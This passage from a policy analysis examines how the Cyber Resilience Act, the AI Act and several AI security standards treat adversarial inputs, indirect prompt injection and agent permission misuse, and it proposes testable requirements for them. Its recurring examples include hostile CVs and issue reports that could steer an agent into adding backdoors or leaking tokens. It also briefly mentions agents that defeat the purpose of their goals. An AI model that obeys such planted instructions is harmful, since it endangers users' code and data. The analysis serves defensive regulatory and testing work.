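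The reporting duty doesn't oblige vendors to look for attacks. In its FAQs, the European Commission lists customer complaints, researchers' reports and the manufacturer's own monitoring as ways to learn of exploitation, but adds that manufacturers need not monitor these channels to comply with the duty. If two coding agents are equally vulnerable, the vendor that keeps better records will probably file more reports.

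## Does the law already require what the standards leave out?

As worded, the CRA and the EU's AI Act largely require manufacturers to deal with the attacks that the standards leave out. The CRA's duties are much broader than the tests described so far, and the AI Act names several attacks on models. A product can therefore pass every test in a standard and still break the law behind it. However, the laws leave more of a gap in which products they cover, and as of December 2026 neither law's security requirements apply yet.

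### The wording of the two laws

The CRA's first essential requirement is that a product must have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Under Article 13, the manufacturer must assess those risks, considering at least the product's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable use and conditions of use. Reading strangers' issue reports is part of the coding agent's intended purpose. If the vendor does not assess what those reports could make the agent do, it has probably breached this duty, whichever standard it followed.

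Lawmakers made these requirements broad on purpose. Recital 8 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls for "objective-oriented and technology-neutral" requirements, which don't need a new clause for every new attack. For high-risk AI systems, recital 51 adds that the risk assessment should consider "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, behaviour or performance", such as adversarial attacks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Recitals help courts and authorities interpret a law, but they don't create duties themselves.

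Article 15(5) of the AI Act does create a duty. In the official text, which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, high-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by outsiders "to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the maker's measures must address:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake";
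- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data from a model;
- model flaws.

The wording of Article 15(5) covers all three kinds of attack that conventional standards miss, although it doesn't list prompt injection. A CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate is arguably an input designed to cause a mistake, and its author is certainly trying to alter the system's output. An attacker who gets an agent to email out private files has altered the agent's use.

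The adopted AI Act sets out the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5), though some papers, including the one by Nannini and colleagues, cite it as Article 15(4). Paragraph 4 covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The distinction matters because the CRA lets manufacturers carry over proof of cybersecurity to the AI Act but not proof of robustness. For example, if a high-risk detector misses people in fog, that is a robustness problem, but missing people in specially printed jackets is at least partly a cybersecurity problem.

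### Which products fall outside

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Coding agents normally face only the Act's transparency rules.

The home camera probably isn't high-risk either. AI in a physical product can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside examination under certain EU product laws. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the AI Act, clarified that an examination required solely for risks other than health and safety doesn't meet the second condition. A camera therefore doesn't become high-risk just because a notified body must examine its cybersecurity.

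The CRA covers far more products, but it excludes some web applications. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's final guidance places browser extensions and installed apps within the law's scope. It excludes a web application that people use only through a browser, unless the application supports the functionality of a covered product.

If the coding agent's vendor withdrew its editor extension and offered the agent only on a website, where developers connect their repositories and type in tasks, the CRA would normally no longer apply. The same model could still read the same issue report and add the same backdoor. If the vendor also offered a phone app that needed the service, the service would probably count as remote data processing and fall under the CRA again.

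Other EU rules still apply to web services. The CRA's recitals refer to Directive 2022/2555, known as NIS2, which requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage their cybersecurity risks. But NIS2 regulates companies and doesn't set requirements for each product they offer.

| Product | CRA | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Home camera | Yes | Probably not |
| Coding agent, editor extension | Yes | Normally no |
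| Coding agent, website only | Normally no | Normally no |
| Recruitment agent, installed software | Yes | Yes |
| Recruitment agent, website only | Normally no | Yes |

The gap for the coding agent on a website is in product law as well as in the standards. The company that supplies the agent's model may have duties under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, but Nannini and colleagues explain that those rules govern the model, not the agent that another company builds on it.

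### What an inspector can check

Broad duties work well against a manufacturer that has done nothing. For example, if a coding agent's risk assessment doesn't mention text from strangers, an inspector can point to a clear omission.

Compliance is much harder to judge when a manufacturer has taken some precautions. Suppose the maker of a recruitment agent reports that 1% of the hidden instructions in its test CVs succeeded. Under Article 15(5), the maker's technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The CRA's general duty also depends on what is appropriate. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate or specifies how many attempts or what level of attacker skill to test against, so one inspector could accept the 1% and another could reject it. The maker's engineers also can't tell from the law when the agent is secure enough to sell.

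The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page is equally general, advising only that solutions should suit the system's risks and context. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of Article 15, finds challenges in putting these duties into practice. One of its stated aims is to inform the standards and benchmarks that would supply the missing detail.

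Following a harmonised standard could even make the inspector's job harder. Under Article 27, a product that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the essential requirements the standard covers, and those requirements can be much broader than the threats the drafters had in mind. For example, the CRA requires products to protect the integrity of data and programs, and a standard might cover this with clauses on encryption and signed updates. A coding agent's vendor could meet those clauses and claim the presumption of conformity for the whole integrity requirement, even though instructions in an issue report could still make the agent change the login code.

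An authority could reasonably reply that the standard covers only part of the integrity requirement, or that the vendor's risk assessment was inadequate. But it would have to make that case against a vendor that had done everything in the standard. Without the presumption, the vendor would have to show from the start how its product protects integrity.

### Can CRA compliance count as AI Act compliance?

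Some products fall under both laws, such as a recruitment agent that an employer installs on its own computers. To spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, Article 12 of the CRA treats such a product as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold:

- the product meets the security requirements in Part I of Annex I;
- the manufacturer's processes meet the vulnerability handling requirements in Part II;
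- the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

A maker might try to use this as a shortcut:

1. It follows harmonised standards that cover every essential requirement in the CRA but never mention attacks on AI.
2. Article 27 gives it a presumption of conformity with the CRA, which appears to satisfy the first two conditions.
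3. It writes in its declaration that the agent also achieves the level required by Article 15.
4. It claims that the agent now meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, although nobody has tested it with a hostile CV.

The argument fails at the third step. Following a harmonised standard under the CRA creates a presumption of conformity only with the CRA's own requirements, so it doesn't establish compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act. The third condition would also be pointless if meeting the CRA's requirements were always enough. Recital 51 supports this stricter reading, since it deems a system compliant only "in so far as" the declaration covers the AI Act's requirements. A maker whose risk assessment ignored the attacks named in that recital would also struggle to show that it met even the first condition.

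The stricter reading seems clearly better, but it may be hard to enforce. A declaration of conformity is a short document that names the product, the manufacturer, the standards used and any certificate from a notified body. The CRA's template has no dedicated field for test results, so the evidence would have to be in the technical documentation, which the manufacturer keeps and shows to authorities on request.

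The maker of a recruitment agent will normally carry out the AI Act's assessment itself. If the maker has misread Article 12, it might not find out until an authority asks for the file. The CRA is stricter about important and critical products. If one of these would otherwise qualify for self-assessment under the AI Act, its maker must still follow the CRA's assessment procedure for cybersecurity.

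The July 2026 amendments repeat the rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act. According to recital 19, this is meant to make the rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The new paragraph refers back to all the conditions in Article 12, so the third still applies, but it doesn't explain what a manufacturer must do to meet that condition.

### When the duties start

The amendments also postponed Article 15. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including cybersecurity requirement for Article 6(1) high-risk AI systems* records the original date for AI in regulated products.

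| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| CRA reporting | 11 September 2026 | Unchanged |
| CRA security requirements | 11 December 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act Article 15, listed uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 15, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU now treats machinery separately. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

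The European Union lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the main reasons for the postponement. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

Under both laws, vendors may have to comply before the relevant standards are ready. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the AI Act's cybersecurity standard was still a working draft, and that the standards bodies aimed to complete their most delayed drafts by the end of the year. The CRA's timetable is tighter, with most of the detailed horizontal standards due only six weeks before the law applies in full. No vertical standard covers the coding agent, so its vendor may have to explain in its own technical documentation how the agent meets each requirement, without a presumption of conformity.

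Under Article 27 of the CRA, the Commission can fill such gaps by adopting common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It can do so only if the standards bodies have refused its request for a standard, missed the deadline or delivered one that doesn't comply with the request, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. The Commission could use this power to write requirements for AI agents without a new law, though it would still have to work out how to test them.

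Some products will be exempt from Article 15 for longer because they were already on sale. For example, a company that sells its first recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after 2 December without meeting Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. One lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt the whole model line. Makers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

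An AI agent may not keep the exemption for long, because vendors often replace the language model, and doing so would probably count as a significant change in design. A vendor could keep the exemption by staying with an old model, but the old model may be easier to attack than its successor.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's law for consumer devices is much narrower than the CRA. Since April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have banned universal default passwords. Manufacturers must also tell buyers how to report security problems and how long the device will receive security updates. Inspectors can check these requirements quickly and would rarely disagree about the result.

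These regulations contain no general duty to make a device secure against the risks it faces, so the objection about broad legal duties is weak in the UK. A home camera could meet every requirement and still fail to detect any intruder wearing a printed jacket. The regulations do not apply to the coding agent, because they cover connected devices and not software sold separately.

The United States has no federal law comparable to the CRA. Much of the relevant material is voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST, which a US manufacturer can generally ignore unless a customer's contract or a sector's rules require following it. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act, US NIST Target Cyberattacks on AI Systems* (2024) notes that Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act mentions some of the same risks that NIST had identified, including data poisoning and model evasion.

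California is a partial exception. Since 2020, it has required connected devices to have reasonable security features that suit their nature and function, a duty similar to the CRA's general one. But for devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, the law treats a unique preset password as a reasonable security feature. A camera maker could rely on that rule without testing the person detector.

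## How far do AI-specific standards close the gaps?

AI-specific standards close part of the gap by covering adversarial inputs and prompt injection, which conventional standards leave out. But most of these requirements are too general for a tester to determine whether a product meets them. The most detailed ones are in a European draft for high-risk AI systems. NIST has not yet published its controls for agents. Permissions are the weakest area, because limiting an agent to the permissions it needs doesn't stop it from misusing them.

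### EN 304 223: ETSI's baseline for AI systems

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is the closest AI counterpart to EN 303 645, the standard for consumer devices. It applies to AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice.

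The standard has thirteen principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. Most provisions are requirements, marked by "shall", and the rest are recommendations, marked by "should". Most principles list who has to act. The coding agent's vendor counts as a developer, and if it runs the agent on its own servers, it is probably a system operator too.

No EU law makes companies follow EN 304 223. The Estonian standards catalogue's entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no related directive or regulation. Unless the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, following it gives no presumption of conformity with the CRA or the AI Act. Customers can still require it in contracts. It could also spread through supply chains, since companies that work with an external provider should check that the provider follows it.

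**Adversarial inputs.** ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" that cause errors or unintended outcomes. This definition covers both the intruder's printed jacket and the stranger's issue report. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to design and build systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure".

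EN 303 645 and IEC 62443-4-2 contain no comparable requirement. A camera maker that had never considered printed patterns would clearly have missed this one. But the standard doesn't specify how much resistance the word "withstand" requires. A strict tester would have to fail every camera, because an attacker who buys the camera and extracts its model can probably compute a pattern that works. A lenient tester could pass any camera whose maker had tried some adversarial training. Another provision favours the lenient reading, since it acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls.

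**Prompt injection.** ETSI names indirect prompt injection only in the introduction, as one of the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software. The general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks implicitly covers it. The threat modelling provision gives three examples of AI-specific attacks: data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about the training data. A vendor could consider all three and still overlook the risk from the issue report.

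One recommendation that comes closer is for developers to check that a model's outputs don't give system operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This describes direct injection quite well, but it doesn't cover the attacker who matters most, the stranger who writes an issue report, because that person neither operates nor uses the coding agent.

**Tool privileges.** When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its permissions on them must be "only provided as required for functionality" and risk assessed. This improves on access-control clauses written around a logged-in user because it applies to the AI system itself. It should work well for an agent that only summarises email, which needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages. A tester can confirm that the agent has no permission to do either.

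It does much less for the coding agent, whose functions include editing any file in the project. An agent that adds a backdoor could have exactly the permissions that ETSI allows, as it could under the conventional clauses on least privilege.

**Changes after release.** EN 304 223 goes well beyond the conventional standards in this area. Developers and system operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and operators must tell end-users before updating a model. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing. They should also help operators respond to model changes, for example with versioned interfaces. If the coding agent's supplier followed these provisions, it would have to tell users before replacing the model.

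System operators must also log system and user actions to support incident investigations, a requirement missing from the draft browser standard. However, ETSI only recommends repeat testing after a major update and doesn't define "major update", so a supplier could treat a retrained model as a minor update.

A vendor could follow EN 304 223 and still breach the CRA. The ETSI standard lets system operators choose controls partly based on cost and "corporate risk tolerance". Under the Commission's final guidance on the CRA, manufacturers can't use either to justify a remaining risk. These provisions address different roles, so the conflict arises mainly for a company that both makes and runs the product.

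ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers to test all models and systems they release "as part of a security assessment process", and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It doesn't specify which attacks to try or how many attempts to make. Guidance on assessment is in a companion document, TS 104 216, much as TS 103 701 accompanies the standard for consumer devices. A companion document can specify what evidence testers should collect, but the requirement it supports sets no level of resistance to attack that a system must reach.

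### prEN 18282: the draft for the AI Act

The AI Act's cybersecurity standard is likely to have more legal weight. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing it at the Commission's request and submitted a draft for public enquiry in May 2026. *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) is meant to support the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5).

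The finished standard will be voluntary. But if the Commission cites it, a recruitment agent that follows it will be presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers. The coding agent normally isn't a high-risk system. Its vendor may apply the standard anyway, but the agent would not be presumed to conform with the CRA as a result.

Under the draft, a provider starts with the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then selects measures and tests them. The draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems listed in Article 15(5), such as data poisoning and model evasion.

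The draft improves on EN 304 223 mainly in testing. According to its scope, it is meant to provide "objective criteria to enable decisions" on whether a measure achieves its goal. Its testing chapter has clauses on designing adversarial tests, what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Attacker knowledge matters because a pattern designed on a public model may not work on the camera's own model.

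If a listed technique isn't "reasonably attainable", a provider can also use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This seems sensible, because some robustness certificates require 100,000 model runs per picture. But two providers could then follow the same standard with very different levels of protection, and an authority would have to judge their reasons.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example covers an input with a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", which could exclude the pattern on the intruder's jacket. That pattern isn't small, since it may change thousands of pixels in the home camera's image by half their full range. A tester who relied on this definition might add faint noise to digital pictures and never test a printed pattern.

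CEN-CENELEC define model evasion separately, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. The two appear in the same clause on measures, so a careful tester should consider both.

#### Where prompt injection fits

CEN-CENELEC explicitly define prompt injection, which Article 15(5) does not. In the indirect form, an attacker "embeds instructions within data that are later processed as input". This describes a hidden instruction in a CV, so a provider could hardly claim that the threat was outside the standard.

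Prompt injection gets less space than the older attacks, however. Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have their own clause, with a separate heading for each kind of measure. All the threats specific to generative models share one undivided clause of about a page. No heading in the testing chapter mentions prompt injection, although a provider could test for it under adversarial or red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers). A short clause can still be strict, as the rule on default passwords is.

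The definitions also overlap. Data poisoning normally means tampering with training data, but the draft's definition includes data used "during inference or retrieval processes". A false note in an agent's memory or a hostile CV could therefore count as poisoning, and the CV also fits the definitions of indirect prompt injection and model evasion. The draft has a specific clause on testing resistance to poisoning, so how a provider classifies an attack may influence which tests it runs.

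#### Who is responsible for permissions?

It is less clear which standard covers tool privileges. CEN-CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity requirements for the supporting infrastructure outside the draft's scope, and none of its clause headings mentions permissions or tools. A check that stops an agent from opening the payroll database is ordinary access control, so a provider might conclude that it belongs under the CRA's standards, whose drafters might assume that an AI standard covers agents. As of April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, nobody had published a mapping between the CRA's horizontal requirements and those in prEN 18282.

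Nannini and colleagues expect the AI standard to cover privileges. They think the duty in Article 15 implies that an agent must not exceed the rights of the user who asked it to act, that the model must be unable to get around access controls, and that open-ended abilities such as running arbitrary code need limits. One of several engineering requirements they derive from this is to reduce an agent's privileges when its input is less trustworthy.

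For the coding agent, that might mean losing write access to the login code as soon as it reads a stranger's issue report. The developer would have to restore access if the reported bug was in that code. This would go much further than EN 304 223, which sets the same limit on permissions whether the agent is reading the vendor's instructions or a stranger's text.

### ISO/IEC 27090: advice without requirements

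ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on cybersecurity for AI systems, may be the best fit in subject matter for the missing threats. Nannini and colleagues list prompt injection, adversarial manipulation of a model's behaviour, and privilege escalation through tool chains, in which an agent gains access by combining tools. ISO registered the final draft on 12 March 2026, and Nannini and colleagues expected publication within weeks.

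ISO/IEC 27090 contains no testable "shall" requirements, so a product can neither pass nor fail it. It also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A vendor that advertised its coding agent as compliant with the standard would be telling customers very little.

The guidance could still affect what vendors have to do. The CRA requires a risk assessment but, as vehicle standards show, a team can complete one properly without knowing about the relevant attack. A published international list of attacks makes that less likely. An inspector could also cite the list if the coding agent's vendor has left text from strangers out of its assessment.

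Vendors may instead advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which does contain requirements, but for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate means that an auditor has examined the vendor's management system, which isn't evidence that a particular agent resists prompt injection.

### NIST: unfinished overlays and a new taxonomy

In the United States, NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

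An overlay customises the catalogue for a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay's writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For instance, if a control requires regular privilege reviews but doesn't set the interval, an overlay for agents could set it to a week.

NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. When it updated the project page on 20 October 2026, it had posted no control text for either agent overlay. The only overlay text available was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, such as systems that review CVs. The outline is for organisations that already have NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems (NIST, 2026). NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began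 in October 2025.

There are therefore no requirements for agents yet that could be quoted or tested, and the finished overlays will be voluntary for most companies. They will also have a different audience from product security standards, because SP 800-53 is mainly for organisations that run information systems. An agent overlay might cover how a company should restrict the coding agent its developers use, which would help, but it wouldn't necessarily cover how the vendor should build the agent. The proposed overlay for AI developers might cover more of the vendor's work.

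Other recent US publications close the gaps only partly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends limiting agents' access "to what is necessary to perform intended tasks", but it deals mainly with agents that act against their operators' wishes without an attacker's involvement.

A draft taxonomy from 9 November 2026 is more relevant. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), with authors from NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. According to NIST's announcement, the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments are open until 18 December 2026.

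A taxonomy imposes no requirements, but standards committees need one. Without agreed terms, one laboratory could test a hostile CV as data poisoning and another as prompt injection. Taxonomies also go out of date quickly. When ETSI published EN 304 223 in December 2025, the standard cited the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although a 2025 edition already existed.

NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. This is an argument against relying on a single assessment before sale, but a manufacturer would still need to know what to monitor and when to act.

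### Studies that count covered threats

Two studies from 2026 try to measure how much of the problem existing documents cover.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 AI security frameworks against a catalogue of threats to groups of cooperating agents. They submitted the study in response to a NIST request for information, and worked in four phases:

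1. They compiled a technical description of such systems, 86 chapters long.
2. They prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of it. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which a professional certified in agentic AI by the chipmaker NVIDIA reviewed.
3. They planned a literature search for each threat.
4. They began carrying out the searches, and this phase was still under way when they wrote the paper.

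The final catalogue has 193 main threats in nine categories, including injection, memory poisoning, data leakage and the coupling between agents and tools. The researchers scored every framework on each threat using a three-point scale.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative did best overall, with 65.3% coverage. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did best on the development and operation phases. The lowest category averages were 1.231 for non-determinism (the same input can lead to different behaviour) and 1.340 for data leakage, both below the researchers' expected minimum of 2.

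Only five of the 193 threats had no coverage in any framework, so most of the advice seems to exist somewhere, at least in outline. But a vendor would have to assemble it from many documents, and probably few of the threats are covered thoroughly in any of them.

Nannini and colleagues compared the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act with a survey by Kim and others that sorts threats to agents into five categories. They judged that the standards deal substantively with two, prompt injection and privilege management. They found no corresponding provisions for the other three: attacks on the protocols that agents use to communicate, exploitation of agents' interfaces, and problems of governance and autonomy, such as an agent that satisfies the wording of its goal while defeating the purpose.

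They also name three risks for which providers will need their own specifications: agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, and tools that an agent discovers while running. The coding agent can face all three. These gaps remain partly because the survey by Kim and others appeared too late for the drafters of prEN 18282 to use.

### What does a coverage score measure?

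The judgement that the standards cover two of the five categories is based on inference from the AI Act. Most of the drafts, including prEN 18282, were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote their paper, so they worked out what any standard implementing the Act would have to contain. They warned readers not to treat their conclusions as claims about specific draft text.

That is a reasonable way to work with confidential documents, but it can't show that a committee has written the clause it should have. The paper isn't entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere it says that prEN 18282 contains provisions on privilege minimisation and explicitly identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. Readers can't tell whether these statements are based on the confidential text or on the same reasoning.

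The May 2026 draft supports the half of the judgement about prompt injection, because it defines both forms and has a clause on threats to generative models. Its definitions and clause headings don't provide similar support for the half about privilege management. One of the clauses could still contain a requirement on permissions, but for now that half is a prediction.

The scores from Nguyen and colleagues have a different weakness, which comes from how they built the catalogue. They told the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models in NIST's publications and elsewhere. This makes sense for a study of what is new about groups of agents, but it excludes many of the threats that existing frameworks were written to address, so those frameworks will tend to score badly. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same documents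 cover a single coding agent.

A score also depends on how finely the researchers divide each threat. Their category for agents and tools includes six entries on ways a user interface can hide what an agent is doing. One of these covers tools that run invisibly behind inline suggestions, and a later entry covers the same problem. Suppose a catalogue has ten entries, six on confusing approval screens and one on indirect prompt injection. A document with good advice on approval screens could score 60%, while a standard that completely prevented indirect prompt injection would score 10%.

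Even the 65.3% coverage that Nguyen and colleagues report for the OWASP initiative is hard to interpret, because they also report that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both could be true if, for example, the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score. The initiative's average would then be 1.96, just under the expected minimum of 2, but a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%.

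The larger problem is that these scores measure whether a document addresses a threat, and a document can do that in one sentence. EN 304 223 would get some credit for adversarial inputs because it requires developers to design systems to "withstand" them. Two cameras could both claim to meet that requirement even if a printed jacket defeated one every time and the other almost never. ETSI's password rule would add only one threat to a coverage score, but a laboratory can determine whether a product meets it.

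### Coverage by threat

The table therefore distinguishes between kinds of coverage. A testable requirement is a mandatory clause that a tester could judge as met or unmet, at least in clear cases. A broad requirement is mandatory but doesn't specify how much protection is enough. "Guidance only" includes recommendations.

The table separates two problems with permissions. An agent may have permissions it doesn't need, as when an email summariser can delete messages. It may also misuse permissions it needs, as when the coding agent adds a backdoor. The entries for prEN 18282 are based on its scope, definitions and clause headings, and "unclear" means that these don't give enough information to decide. The finished standard could differ.

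| Threat | EN 303 645 | IEC 62443-4-2 | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft, high-risk AI) | ISO/IEC 27090 | NIST agent overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Absent | Absent | Broad requirement | Testable requirement | Guidance only | Absent so far |
| Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Absent | Broad requirement | Broad requirement | Guidance only | Absent so far |
| Permissions the agent doesn't need | Guidance only | Testable requirement | Testable requirement | Unclear | Guidance only | Absent so far |
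| Misuse of permissions the agent needs | Absent | Dual approval, at the highest security level only | Absent | Unclear | Guidance at most | Absent so far |
| Injection passed from one agent to another | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, according to Nannini and colleagues | Guidance at most | Absent so far |

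## What would a testable requirement for an agent look like?

A testable requirement for an agent needs a criterion that a tester can apply without deciding how much protection is enough. A standards committee can choose from three kinds of requirement. Process requirements concern the vendor's work, such as assessing risks and running attacks. Performance requirements limit how often attacks succeed. Architecture requirements rule out certain actions whatever the model outputs. The draft clauses below illustrate each kind for the coding agent and don't come from any published standard.

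### A process requirement

> The vendor shall list every source of text that the agent reads and that an outsider can write to, and shall attack the agent through each source before release. The agent passes if the tester finds no source missing from the list and the vendor's records include a test of each source and a decision on each successful attack.

A tester could check this much the way a laboratory checks passwords under ETSI's scheme, by comparing the documentation with the product. A vendor that had never considered issue reports would not meet the clause.

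The requirement has two loopholes. A vendor could find that a third of the attacks succeed, write "risk accepted" beside each one, and pass. It could also pass because its attacks were weak, even if it tested in good faith. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, tried an automated attacker that improves its text based on earlier results. Against most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper warns that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims resistance only to fixed attacks. A vendor could report the same result as evidence that its product withstood adversarial testing.

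The standard could close the second loophole by requiring testers to prove that their method works, for instance by first successfully attacking a reference agent with a known weakness. If they can't, the verdict should be ETSI's INCONCLUSIVE rather than a pass.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the mathematical reason. A clean result multiplies the odds that an agent is unsafe by:

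Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the chance that the test breaks an unsafe agent, and q₀ is the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, one clean result cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If both are 90%, or both are zero, Λ is 1 and a clean result leaves the odds unchanged. An attack success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

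### A performance requirement

> Fewer than 1% of attacks through issue reports or web pages shall make the agent add a backdoor or reveal its repository token. The agent passes if none of 300 independent attacks succeeds.

The number 300 comes from a short calculation. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An agent with a true rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so a pass supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The exact minimum is 299 attacks. As a rule of thumb, n attacks with no successes support a rate below 3/n at the same confidence, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks. If the committee allowed one success and kept the 1% limit, it would need 473 attacks.

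Very low limits on failure rates quickly become impractical to test. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises a consultation response in which Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs agents with 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Demonstrating 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

A 1% limit is also weaker than it sounds, because attackers can try again. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

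1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Posting an issue report is free, so 100 attempts is not many.

A vendor could exploit the clause by retaking the test in private until its agent passes. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing each time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. Vendors should have to register each test in advance and report all the results.

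A vendor could also lower the average by adding attacks that are easy to block. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes the pooled success rate over all attempts from the average of the rates for each case. Suppose none of 900 attempts through web pages succeed, but 5 of 10 attempts through issue reports do. The pooled rate is 5 in 910, or 0.5%, while the average of the two rates is 25%. The vendor could meet a low limit on the pooled rate even though attacks through issue reports succeed half the time, so the limit should apply to each route and each kind of harm separately.

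### Attackers who learn

The calculation assumes that the 300 attacks are independent and resemble the ones the agent will face. Neither is likely to be true.

If testers reword ten attacks thirty times each, they have learned about ten attacks, not 300. Treating exact repetitions as independent tests is also misleading. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran five attack tasks against an agent 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others.

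A real attacker studies what failed and changes the text. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same agent, which ran on a Claude model from October 2024, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%. The problem isn't limited to that older model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on one small model, the best fixed attack on each of several defences succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

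One remedy is to count a whole campaign as a single trial. The attacker gets a fixed budget, say one working day, and can adapt freely, but the campaign counts as one success or failure. *Cortex* and *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) both treat adaptive attacks this way. The latter simulates attackers who respond to the agent's choices over several rounds, then calculates an upper limit on how often the agent still chooses the right tools.

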